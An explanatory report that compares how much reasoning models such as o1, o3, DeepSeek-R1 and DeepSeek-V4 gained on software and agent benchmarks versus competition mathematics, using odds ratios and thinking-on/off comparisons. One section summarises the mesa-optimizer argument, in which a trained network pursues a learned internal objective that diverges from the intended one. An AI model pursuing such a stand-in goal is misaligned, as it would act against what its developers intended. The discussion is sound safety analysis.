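# How much reasoning models gained on software, agent and long tasks compared with mathematics

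## What is a reasoning model, and what would count as a fair comparison?

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out its reasoning at length before it answers or acts. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Both made large gains on competition mathematics. Developers have since used reasoning models for other tasks, such as fixing software, operating a computer, or handling a customer's request over many steps. It is less clear whether the gains on these tasks are as large, and how much of them comes from the written reasoning rather than from other changes made to the models at the same time.

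### How thinking works and how developers train it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run goes through a fixed number of layers (61 in the larger model that DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026)), and each layer works on the output of the layer below. This limits how many dependent steps can happen before any one token appears. An answer given in the first token has to be worked out within that limit, but if the model writes intermediate results first, later runs can build on them, and the chain of steps can continue for as long as the text does. Serial deliberation is computation in which each step needs the result of the one before. Thinking is the text a reasoning model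 writes for itself, before an answer or an action, to extend this computation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, compares how systems with and without reasoning answer a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. The system without reasoning immediately answered "a sugar cube", then explained why that fit every clue. The reasoning system checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before settling on the coffee bean. The first system also wrote plenty of text, but only after it had answered, so the text could not improve the answer.

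Models need training to do this well. DeepSeek described one method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company took a base model, meaning a network that had so far only learned to continue text, and applied reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, each with its thinking between two markers and its answer after them. A program scored the attempts by rule. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code against test cases. Attempts that kept to the format earned a further reward of equal weight. Nobody graded the content of the thinking. Each attempt then received an "advantage", its reward $r_i$ relative to the rest of its group:

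$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all follow the required format. The correct ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and training adjusts the weights to make every token of the correct attempts more likely, including the thinking. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that question. Over 10,400 training steps, the thinking grew steadily longer, although the reward included nothing for length.

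The method needs verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a program can check. A competition problem with a numerical answer is about the easiest kind to check, which is probably part of why mathematics came first.

Longer thinking costs money and time, so developers also train in a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much of it a model does. For DeepSeek-V4 the company trained specialist models for three modes (no thinking, high and max) with different penalties on length, and then trained one model to imitate its specialists. For a successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it put an effort number $b$ between 1 and 100 in the prompt and took away reward according to the length of the thinking:

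$$r^{\text{len}} = -\min\left\{C_{\max},\; k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of thinking tokens, $L_{\text{norm}}$ a reference length and $C_{\max}$ a cap on the penalty. The factor $k(b)$ shrinks exponentially as the effort number rises, and the constant $\tau$ sets how fast. A thousand extra tokens therefore add a large penalty at low effort and a small one at high effort. Since training compares attempts only with others at the same effort, the model learns to stop early at low settings unless more thinking is likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

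### Agents and the tests for them

An agent is a model run in a loop in which it acts through tools, sees the result, and acts again. The program around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools and runs the loop. Suppose a calendar program shows events from 29 February on 1 March. The scaffold gives the model the bug report and access to a command line. The model writes a search command, and the scaffold runs it and returns a list of files that deal with dates. The model opens one of them, finds a function that gives February 28 days in every year, and edits it. It then runs the test suite, and two tests fail because another function relied on the old behaviour. The model edits that function too, runs the tests again, and stops when they all pass.

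A reasoning model can write out its reasoning before each of these actions. In non-thinking mode, it issues the next command without doing so, though that command can still depend on the previous result. DeepSeek allowed its V4 models up to 500 steps in such a loop on coding tasks, with only a command line and a file editor as tools.

A handful of tests supply most of the evidence:

- **AIME and HMMT** are American mathematics competitions for strong secondary-school students. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the HMMT problems that developers give to models also have short answers that a program can check.
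- **SWE-bench Verified** consists of 500 real bug reports and requests from public code repositories, which human experts have checked for fairness. The model writes a change to the code and unit tests decide whether it works. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page sorts the tasks by how long they take, and 455 of the 500 take under an hour. The firm no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated, with the leader at 97%.
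- **SWE-bench Pro** has the same form, with larger changes to larger bodies of code.
- **Terminal-Bench** sets jobs on a command line, such as building a program from source or configuring a server, and checks the state of the machine afterwards.
- **Tau-bench** puts the agent in customer service. It must follow company rules while it talks to a customer whom another language model simulates, and the score depends on whether the company's database ends up right.
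- **OSWorld** asks for tasks in ordinary desktop applications, which the agent operates by screenshot, mouse and keyboard.

Scores on these tests start from very different levels, so comparing gains in percentage points can mislead. A rise from 50% to 80% is 30 points and a rise from 80% to 94% is only 14, but the second score had far less room to rise. The odds ratio accounts for this by dividing the odds of success after a change by the odds before it. The odds go from 1 to 4 in the first case and from 4 to about 15.7 in the second, so both changes roughly quadruple them. The odds ratio is one of several conventions, and it is less reliable near 100%, where a few broken test items can change it a lot.

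### Four things "the gain from reasoning" can mean

People most often compare **a newer model with an older one**, such as o1 with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that came before it. That is the right comparison for a customer choosing between the two. But a developer may change the data, network size, training, tools and scaffold between releases, so the difference in scores doesn't show how much each one contributed.

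**Reasoning training** is the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to use thinking well. To isolate its effect, one tests the same base model before and after that training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the experimental model from the training run described above, comes close to allowing this comparison because DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run. But its thinking also became much longer, so the gain reflects both better thinking and more of it. When DeepSeek doubled the permitted length of an attempt at step 8,200, accuracy and length both jumped.

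**Thinking at the time of use** should be measured by testing the same weights with thinking on and off, or at several levels of effort. *DeepSeek-V4* reports such a comparison for both mathematics and agent tasks, which makes it unusually useful. But on the reasoning tests, the non-thinking mode was limited to 8,000 tokens and the max mode to 384,000, so part of the gap there may come from the difference in limits. The standard mathematics prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step, so a model in non-thinking mode could still reason within its answer, up to its token limit. For the coding agents, DeepSeek gives a single limit of 512,000 tokens.

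Comparing agents is further complicated because changing the effort level can alter what an agent does as well as how much it thinks. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, higher effort also makes its Claude models read more files, check more of their work and get further through a task before returning to the user. The setting works even with thinking switched off, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, and lower effort then means fewer tool calls. So if an agent scores better at high effort, the improvement may come from the extra thinking or from extra test runs. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* also describes models that, even with thinking turned on, may think in one turn of a conversation and not in the next.

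The scaffold used in a test could also make thinking look less useful than it is. DeepSeek's V4 models keep all their earlier thinking while they use tools, but they may lose it in scaffolds that pass tool results to the model as if they were user messages. DeepSeek recommends non-thinking models for those scaffolds.

The on/off comparison isn't possible for some models. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6 lists an effort level of "none", while its guidance for the later GPT-6.1 Sol starts at "low", so outsiders can vary the later model's thinking but can't turn it off.

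The remaining factor is **training on agent tasks**. A developer can give a model thousands of practice jobs with files, tools and tests, and reward the ones it completes. Isolating the effect requires keeping the model and the scaffold the same and varying only the amount of this training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports curves of this kind, with scores on coding-agent tests rising as reinforcement learning continues. Each practice job consisted of a problem, an environment and a way to verify the result. For coding, DeepSeek had some agents design the jobs from real repositories and work sessions, and others attempt them, inspect them for flaws and repair them. The company used a conventional training algorithm and credits the data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains".

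But the agent in those runs was a reasoning model, and DeepSeek applied its effort setting to the agent tasks too. Practice on real repositories may have taught the model better habits with tools or better thinking about code, and we can't distinguish these effects from the curves. DeepSeek also merged models from parallel runs between stages, so the amount of training was not quite the only thing that varied.

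These effects need not be additive. Thinking helps more in a model that has learned to use it. Reasoning training may also improve the answers a model gives without thinking, in which case comparing the model with thinking on and off understates what the training contributed. A clean experiment would train four copies of one base model, with reasoning training, agent training, both or neither, and run each copy with thinking on and off. Hardly anyone could afford that many large training runs. In practice, one has to rely on partial comparisons and keep track of what each held fixed.

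### Why the comparison matters

One reason is economic. Forecasters of AI's effect on the economy may start from mathematics because the gains there were steep and the scoring is clear. If thinking helps much less with a bug fix or an insurance claim than with a competition problem, applying the same rate of improvement to office work will make the forecast too high, or at least too early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" even within a single kind of work, since test results do not reliably predict how useful a system will be in practice.

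The other reason comes from AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when a trained network would itself become an optimizer, meaning a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer. They worry that no programmer writes its objective. Training selects networks for their behaviour, and several objectives can produce the same behaviour in training. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors, it may navigate competently to something red instead of a door.

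They also offer a toy model of why training might favour internal search. Suppose the world contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and training can spend $P$ units of optimization in total. Building a network that performs $x$ units of search for itself at run time costs $f(x)$, and training spreads the remainder over all the situations. Each situation then benefits from

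$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If each additional unit of search takes more training to build than the last, the best choice is to keep adding search until the next unit would take $N$ units of training. The more varied the world, the more search is worth building in. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their model rests on questionable simplifications.

Hubinger and colleagues used the same reasoning to suggest hypotheses about how to make mesa-optimizers less likely. Developers could train systems on narrow tasks, penalise long computation, give networks less ability to store intermediate results, or hard-code a search procedure so that the network has less need to learn one. Hubinger and colleagues thought a penalty on computation might backfire, because if a mesa-optimizer arose anyway, the penalty would favour one that pursues a stand-in for the intended goal that takes little computation.

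They wrote before reasoning models existed, but two of their measures would more or less restrict thinking, which is long computation that stores intermediate results in text. A developer who took the advice today might begin by limiting thinking, and how much performance this sacrificed would depend on the task. If agents do nearly as well without thinking, developers could build useful agents with much less room for deliberation, and only work that resembles competition mathematics would suffer badly. If agents need thinking as much as mathematics does, limiting it would remove most of what makes these models valuable. Even then it would be only a partial measure, since a network can still search within its layers, and an agent can search by trying things and observing the results.

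## How much did the first reasoning models gain on mathematics and on software tasks?

Before reasoning models existed, researchers got ordinary language models to reason in writing by adding instructions such as "think step by step" to a question. By 2024, many researchers assumed that this technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, would help with almost any problem that takes reasoning. In September 2024, the month o1 came out, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption.

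Sprague and colleagues first surveyed 4,642 papers from three of that year's conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with a direct answer. Those papers contained 1,218 comparisons. On average, chain of thought added 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other kinds of task together, the average score rose from 56.1 to 56.8 with chain of thought. They didn't count that as a win, since the longer answers also took more computation.

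They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and found the same pattern. The models gained as much as 66.9 points on a set of school word problems and 41.6 on a set of competition problems, but little or nothing on questions about common sense or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

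To find out why, Sprague and colleagues split problems into a plan and its execution. A model first wrote its plan as a short Python program or a set of logical formulas. It then answered directly, worked through the plan in writing, or passed the plan to an outside program such as a Python interpreter. Having a plan accounted for little of the improvement on many datasets. Working through it in writing helped much more, and using the outside program usually did better still. They concluded that chain of thought is "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such outside programs.

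If that is right, thinking should add less for a software agent than for a model solving mathematics problems, because the agent can run the code and see the result. But the study could only suggest this, because its models answered single questions and it covered almost no long-horizon planning. It also used ordinary models prompted to produce a chain of thought. Sprague and colleagues named models trained more heavily for chain of thought as one way forward, and OpenAI released such a model that same month.

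### The launch of o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported 2024 AIME scores of 9.3% for GPT-4o, 44.6% for o1-preview (the version released that day), and 74.4% for the full o1. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 raised GPT-4o's scores from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics and from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. This pattern fits the earlier finding if physics questions need the most calculation. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks.

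The coding results in the post came from programming contests. On Codeforces, a contest website, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th. Contest problems, like AIME problems, include everything the solver needs in the statement, whereas fixing a bug in a large codebase also involves finding the bug.

Scores for that kind of work followed in December. In a post for developers, OpenAI (2024) gave the latest o1 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified, against 41.3% for o1-preview. On the AIME, the same two models scored 79.2% and 42.0%. The comparison with GPT-4o is in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, which puts o1-preview 8.1 points above GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified and an early version of o1's successor, o3, 22.8 points above o1. Subtracting and adding gives about 33.2% for GPT-4o and 71.7% for the early o3. (The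 paper also puts o1 8.6 points above o1-preview where the developer post implies 7.6. OpenAI tested several versions of o1, which may be why.)

### The DeepSeek pair worked through

DeepSeek's models make a better pair than OpenAI's because more is known about them. DeepSeek built both V3, a general chat model from December 2024, and R1 on the same base network, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists their scores side by side. On the 2024 AIME, V3 scored 39.2% and R1 79.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, V3 scored 42.0% and R1 49.2%. The odds ratios are

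$$\frac{79.8/20.2}{39.2/60.8} = \frac{3.95}{0.645} \approx 6.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{49.2/50.8}{42.0/58.0} = \frac{0.969}{0.724} \approx 1.3$$

DeepSeek-R1's odds of solving an AIME problem were about six times DeepSeek-V3's, and its odds of fixing a bug were a third higher than V3's.

Both tests start near 40% here, so a comparison in percentage points would be similar (40.6 against 7.2). Percentage points mislead near 100%, where scores have little room to rise, and also near 0%. If the tasks in a test range from easy to hard, with most in the middle, a model that solves half of them will find many of the rest only slightly too hard, so a small improvement in ability adds a lot of points. The same improvement adds very little to the score of a model that solves 1%, because few tasks are only slightly too hard for it. A five-point gain from 1% to 6% multiplies the odds by more than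 six, while one from 50% to 55% multiplies them by 1.2.

The odds ratio is unreliable near 100%, especially on a short test. An AIME year has 30 problems, so a score of 96.7% means 29 correct answers. One more mistake would lower the odds from 29 to 14 and roughly halve the ratio.

A test with 30 problems is also a small sample. DeepSeek ran each AIME problem 64 times, which averages out the luck of single attempts but not the effect of which problems were on the test. A rough calculation that treats each test as a random sample of tasks gives 95% ranges of about 1.9 to 19 for the mathematics ratio and 1.0 to 1.7 for the software ratio. The size of the gap is therefore quite uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

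V3 is also an imperfect baseline because, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, DeepSeek had trained it partly on outputs from an earlier version of R1. V3 therefore already had some of the benefit of reasoning training, which may partly explain why it scored 39.2% on the AIME when GPT-4o scored 9.3%. The mathematics gain would probably look larger if it were measured from a model without that benefit.

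### The launch pairs side by side

The table lists the early pairs. The AIME score for o3 comes from a December 2024 news report, *OpenAI announces new o3 model*. The mathematics scores for Anthropic's Claude models come from *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a Microsoft study by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues that used the 2025 AIME. The other scores are the developers' own, and those for GPT-4o and o3 on SWE-bench Verified are worked out as described above.

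| Pair | AIME (%) | Odds ratio | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1-preview | 9.3 → 44.6 | 7.9 | 33.2 → 41.3 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o → o1 (December 2024) | 9.3 → 79.2 | 37 | 33.2 → 48.9 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o → o3 (early version) | 9.3 → 96.7 | about 290 | 33.2 → 71.7 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 39.2 → 79.8 | 6.1 | 42.0 → 49.2 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet → 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0 → 58.7 (2025) | 34 | – | – |

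In every pair with scores for both mathematics and software, mathematics gained far more. The figure of 290 depends on a single missed problem, so it means only "very large".

HackerRank Astra, another software test, has 65 multi-file projects that, unlike contest problems, come without public tests to check an attempt against. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, o1-preview solved about 10 percentage points more of them at the first attempt than GPT-4o did, and o1 added another 3 percentage points, to reach 63.9%. That implies about 51% for GPT-4o and an odds ratio from GPT-4o to o1 of 1.7, close to the 1.9 on SWE-bench Verified.

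### Were these agent tests?

OpenAI ran SWE-bench Verified with a scaffold called Agentless because it had not trained o1-preview to run code or edit files with tools. DeepSeek also used Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed sequence of finding the relevant code, writing possible changes and choosing among them. The software columns therefore measure how well a model can write a fix when a program, rather than the model, decides what to do next.

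The choice of scaffold also matters as much as the choice of model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that GPT-4o solved 23.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with SWE-agent, which lets the model explore and edit the code in a loop, 38.4% with AutoCodeRover and 38.8% with Agentless. Switching from SWE-agent to Agentless doubles the odds of success, a larger gain than R1 made over V3. If GPT-4o's baseline is 38.8% instead of the 33.2% that OpenAI's figures imply, the software odds ratio for o1 falls from 1.9 to 1.5.

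When people put the first reasoning models into an agent loop, the results were often poor. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports tests of many models with SWE-agent on 50 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. DeepSeek-V3 solved 12 and R1 solved none. The V3 tested was a March 2025 update, newer than R1, so the comparison is not quite fair. Still, zero out of 50 is very low for a model that had matched o1 on the full test with Agentless. R1 probably failed because it could not reliably issue the commands that an agent loop depends on. DeepSeek listed tool use among the model's limitations.

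OpenAI's models had mixed results. A website called *Reasoning Model Evaluations* collected early comparisons between o1 and older models. Cognition Labs, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported that o1 was better at backtracking and at finding the root cause of a bug. But the site lists no significant improvement on three agent tests:

- **GAIA** asks questions that require web browsing and other tools. The small model o1-mini scored 37%, GPT-4o 35% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58%.
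- **CORE-Bench** asks an agent to reproduce the results of published research. Here o1-mini scored 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.8%.
- **Cybench** consists of 40 hacking exercises from professional-level competitions, and o1-preview did not clearly improve on earlier models.

The first two are weak evidence because o1-mini was a smaller and cheaper model than the ones it lost to. The site also warns of selection bias, since researchers tend to test reasoning models where they expect an improvement and may not report finding none. If anything, the early record probably overstates how much reasoning models gained.

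OpenAI's December post reported that o1 completed 73.5% of the retail tasks and 54.2% of the airline tasks on tau-bench, a customer service benchmark. The post gave no GPT-4o scores for comparison.

### Why software gained less

One explanation for the smaller gains on software is that the work rewards deliberation less. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a different reason for why R1 showed no "huge improvement" over V3 on software tasks. A mathematics answer takes a moment to check, while checking a software fix means setting up a project and running its tests. This slowed reinforcement learning so much that DeepSeek did little of it on software tasks.

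Scores from the stages of R1's training support DeepSeek's account. R1-Zero, the experimental model whose reinforcement learning covered only mathematics, coding and logic problems, scored 77.9% on the AIME and 43.2% on SWE-bench Verified, only 1.2 points above V3 on the software test. DeepSeek then built R1 in several further stages, adding examples of readable reasoning, general writing and software engineering data. The finished R1 scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME but 6 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, so most of its small software gain seems to have come from the later, more varied training.

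The contrast was even stronger on Aider Polyglot, which requires code edits in a strict format. R1-Zero scored 12.2%, far below V3's 49.6%, and R1 reached 53.3%. Much of R1's gain over R1-Zero must have come from learning to follow instructions, which R1-Zero also did poorly.

R1 gained much more on some coding tests than on others, so its large gains were not limited to mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, R1 scored 65.9% against V3's 36.2%, an odds ratio of 3.4. On Aider Polyglot, the ratio was 1.2. R1's gains on short, self-contained programming problems were closer to its gains on mathematics, and DeepSeek had also used such problems for reinforcement learning. This pattern fits both explanations, since the problems that were easy to train on also seem to need the most deliberation.

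Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores suggest that reasoning was not the key to software tasks. It was not a reasoning model, yet it scored 50.8% on SWE-bench Verified in DeepSeek's comparison, slightly above both R1 and o1. It scored only 16.0% on the 2024 AIME, so whatever made it good at repairing code did little for its competition mathematics.

Software scores also rose quickly with the early o3. The odds ratio on SWE-bench Verified was 2.6 from o1 to o3, compared with 1.9 from GPT-4o to o1. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* attributes the improvement to reasoning and notes that o3 had far more training compute than o1. It also describes o3 writing a slow but simple program to check the output of a faster one, which would be useful in real software work. At o3's release in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had increased reinforcement learning compute about tenfold and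 had used reinforcement learning to teach the model when and how to use tools. The larger gain therefore came with more reasoning training, more thinking and, at least by the release, practice with tools, and the launch scores can't separate the effects of each.

### Gains beyond mathematics

If the early gains had been confined to mathematics, one could suspect that developers had simply trained for mathematics tests. The Microsoft study is the best early evidence against this. In 2025, Balachandran and colleagues ran five reasoning models and four conventional ones on eight kinds of problem. Besides mathematics and science, these included:

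- **Calendar planning**, which means finding a meeting time that satisfies everyone's availability, time zones, priorities and need for breaks.
- **3SAT**, a logic puzzle. Each clause names three conditions, and the model has to set every variable to true or false so that at least one condition in each clause holds.
- **The travelling salesman problem**, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points.
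- **Mazes**, with questions about the number of turns or how two places lie relative to each other.

3SAT and the travelling salesman problem are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Balachandran and colleagues generated new puzzles for both, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The scores below are averages over five runs.

| Task | GPT-4o → o1 (%) | Odds ratio | Claude 3.5 → 3.7 Sonnet (%) | Odds ratio |
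|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 7.3 → 73.3 | 35 | 4.0 → 58.7 | 34 |
| 3SAT | 13.0 → 88.9 | 54 | 12.9 → 61.8 | 11 |
| Calendar planning | 27.9 → 86.1 | 16 | 50.5 → 88.5 | 7.5 |
| Travelling salesman | 10.2 → 45.8 | 7.4 | 13.4 → 47.7 | 5.9 |
| Mazes | 45.1 → 80.0 | 4.9 | – | – |

All of these gains are larger than any in the software column for o1 or R1. The calendar result is the most relevant to office work, since people are paid to arrange meetings under a dozen constraints.

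The gains were uneven. On mazes, R1 scored 47.5%, hardly better than GPT-4o. As the travelling salesman problems got harder, the models' responses grew longer until about the sixth of eight difficulty levels, then stayed about the same length, and accuracy fell sharply. On calendar planning, responses kept getting longer as the constraints tightened, and the models kept more of their accuracy. Longer reasoning also didn't always produce better results. R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three points of each other on the 2025 AIME, though R1 used at least five times as many tokens.

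Balachandran and colleagues also tested how well a conventional model could do with repeated attempts if something could pick out its correct answers. On GPQA, at least one of GPT-4o's five attempts was right 74.2% of the time, close to the best reasoning model's single-attempt average of 77.7%. On 3SAT, GPT-4o reached only 35.1% by the same method, against 96.1% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. With many more attempts, GPT-4o went from 42% to 95% on easy travelling salesman problems but hardly improved on hard ones. So on some tasks reasoning models mostly seem to be more reliable at finding answers that older models sometimes found, while on others they solve problems that older models almost never solve.

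Balachandran and colleagues limited the conventional models to 4,096 tokens per answer but allowed R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 65,536. This favoured the reasoning models and may explain some of the difference in results, although writing at length is part of what reasoning models learn to do. All eight tests put the whole problem in the prompt and require one answer. The results show gains in planning and search as well as mathematics, but none of the tests requires a model to act and then respond to what happens.

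### How much ordinary training was reasoning worth?

Almost a year after o1 launched, Epoch AI tried to measure the gains on a common scale. Before reasoning models, developers improved language models mainly by using more compute for pre-training, the long first stage in which a network learns to continue text. Epoch AI asked how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, and called the answer the compute-equivalent gain.

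The calculation starts with a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, for which one can estimate the compute and look up the scores on a test. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve through these points, so that any amount of compute $C$ gives a predicted score. It then took the reasoning model's score, read off the compute $C^*$ at which the curve reaches it, and divided by the compute $C_0$ that the non-reasoning model had used:

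$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C^*}{C_0}$$

Compute-equivalent gain is closely related to the odds ratio. On a logistic curve, the simplest S-shaped curve, multiplying compute by a given factor always multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. If ten times the compute triples the odds on some test, a reasoning model that triples the odds has a compute-equivalent gain of 10, and one that multiplies them by nine has a gain of 100. Unlike the odds ratio alone, this measure takes into account how hard it was to improve on a test by the old method of increasing compute.

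The result for o1 against GPT-4o on GPQA was about 9. Epoch AI made the same estimate for two mathematics tests and for other pairs of models, including Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude estimates were broadly similar to the OpenAI ones, between 1 and 100 with a central value of around 10. This was a large gain for the added compute, since the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on. Epoch AI thought the gain on these tests was plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer, the network design that all of these models use.

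Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with thinking on or off, so Epoch AI could roughly separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of thinking at the time of use. It treated the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 without thinking as the effect of training, and the further gain with thinking on as the effect of thinking at the time of use. The two contributed about equally. Because these gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold total gain would mean a factor of about 3.2 from each. If this is roughly right, a model keeps a good part of its improvement with thinking off, at least on mathematics and science questions.

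Epoch AI called parts of its own method "quite suspicious" and gave several reasons for caution. The gain has no single true value because it depends on how long the model may think. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor even with thinking off, which makes it harder to separate the effect of training from that of thinking. Epoch had few data points, and some models may have seen test questions during training. Better pre-training methods had also changed the relation between compute and scores, which may have made the estimates too low. Epoch also had to guess how the models in each pair were related. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Anthropic may have changed more than the reasoning training between its two models, in which case the even split would count other improvements as gains from reasoning training.

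Epoch AI then examined every benchmark in its collection that had scores from matched pairs. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of them and rose by more than five percentage points on most of the others. The tests with little or no gain included one of creative writing and one of identifying where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI suspected that reasoning helps most where answers are easy to verify, because developers can train models on such tasks. But it noted exceptions, including a test of open-ended answers on which reasoning models did well.

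These broad gains are encouraging, but the 10-fold estimate came from mathematics and science questions, not software repair or agent work. Epoch AI also acknowledged that benchmarks tend to have definite answers that are easy to check. Reasoning models do best on such tasks, so counting the benchmarks that improved probably overstates how much of ordinary work would improve too.

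## What does the same model lose when its thinking is switched off?

The launch results compare different models, so they can't show how much of a gain comes from thinking. Such comparisons can suggest an effect that doesn't exist. In its tests of how well models give emotional support, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) at first concluded that reasoning training made models worse at showing "warm restraint", because o1, o3 and R1 scored below ordinary chat models. It withdrew the claim after 11 tests that switched thinking on and off within a single model found no effect.

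DeepSeek released V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4-Flash, with 284 billion, in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* gives scores for both in non-thinking, high and max modes, so each model can be compared with and without thinking on mathematics, knowledge, software and tool use.

### DeepSeek-V4 by mode

The table shows each model's score without thinking and in max mode. Several of the tests are new here:

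- **Apex Shortlist** and **IMOAnswerBench** are sets of very hard competition mathematics problems with short final answers.
- **MMLU-Pro** is a harder version of the MMLU exam, and **SimpleQA-Verified** asks short factual questions.
- **SWE-bench Multilingual** extends SWE-bench to more programming languages.
- **MCPAtlas** and **Toolathlon** give an agent a wide range of tools and online services.
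- **BrowseComp** asks for facts that are hard to find on the web.

| Test | V4-Pro, off → max (%) | Odds ratio | V4-Flash, off → max (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematics* | | | | |
| Apex Shortlist | 9.2 → 90.2 | 91 | 9.3 → 85.7 | 58 |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 31.7 → 95.2 | 43 | 40.8 → 94.8 | 26 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 35.3 → 89.8 | 16 | 41.9 → 88.4 | 11 |
| *Contest programming* | | | | |
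| LiveCodeBench | 56.8 → 93.5 | 11 | 55.2 → 91.6 | 8.9 |
| *Science and knowledge* | | | | |
| GPQA Diamond | 72.9 → 90.1 | 3.4 | 71.2 → 88.1 | 3.0 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 45.0 → 57.9 | 1.68 | 23.1 → 34.1 | 1.72 |
| MMLU-Pro | 82.9 → 87.5 | 1.44 | 83.0 → 86.2 | 1.28 |
| *Software agents* | | | | |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.6 → 80.6 | 1.49 | 73.7 → 79.0 | 1.34 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.1 → 67.9 | 1.46 | 49.1 → 56.9 | 1.37 |
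| SWE-bench Multilingual | 69.8 → 76.2 | 1.39 | 69.7 → 73.3 | 1.19 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 52.1 → 55.4 | 1.14 | 49.1 → 52.6 | 1.15 |
| *Tool use* | | | | |
| Toolathlon | 46.3 → 51.8 | 1.25 | 40.7 → 47.8 | 1.33 |
| MCPAtlas | 69.4 → 73.6 | 1.23 | 64.0 → 69.0 | 1.25 |
| BrowseComp | no score → 83.4 | – | no score → 73.2 | – |

With thinking switched off, V4-Pro keeps a tenth of its score on Apex Shortlist and a third on HMMT, both mathematics tests. It keeps between 87% and 94% of its score on the six agent tests that have scores for both modes. The odds ratio between the two modes is at most 1.49 on the agent tests and at least about 11 on the mathematics tests.

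The gains from thinking on the agent tests are in the same range as those on MMLU-Pro, an exam that depends heavily on knowledge. Both models gained more on the short factual questions of SimpleQA-Verified than on any of the agent tests.

The agent gains are small but probably real. Both models improved on all six tests, and chance would rarely produce 12 improvements out of 12. The size of the gain on any single test is uncertain. On SWE-bench Verified, V4-Pro's gain was 35 of the 500 tasks, and a rough calculation that treats the two runs as independent samples gives a 95% range of 1.1 to 2.0 for the odds ratio.

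Most of the gain is already present in high mode, where V4-Pro scores 85.5% on Apex Shortlist and 79.4% on SWE-bench Verified. On MCPAtlas, it scores slightly higher in high mode than in max mode (74.2% against 73.6%).

Thinking also brought large gains outside mathematics and contest programming, on two tests that require the model to use a text of about a million tokens. On CorpusQA, which DeepSeek considers close to real use, V4-Flash rose from 15.5% to 60.5% and V4-Pro from 35.6% to 62.0%. On MRCR, a test of finding passages, V4-Pro rose from 44.7 to 83.5. An agent that has worked for many hours also has a very long record to search, so thinking might matter more on long jobs than the agent tests suggest.

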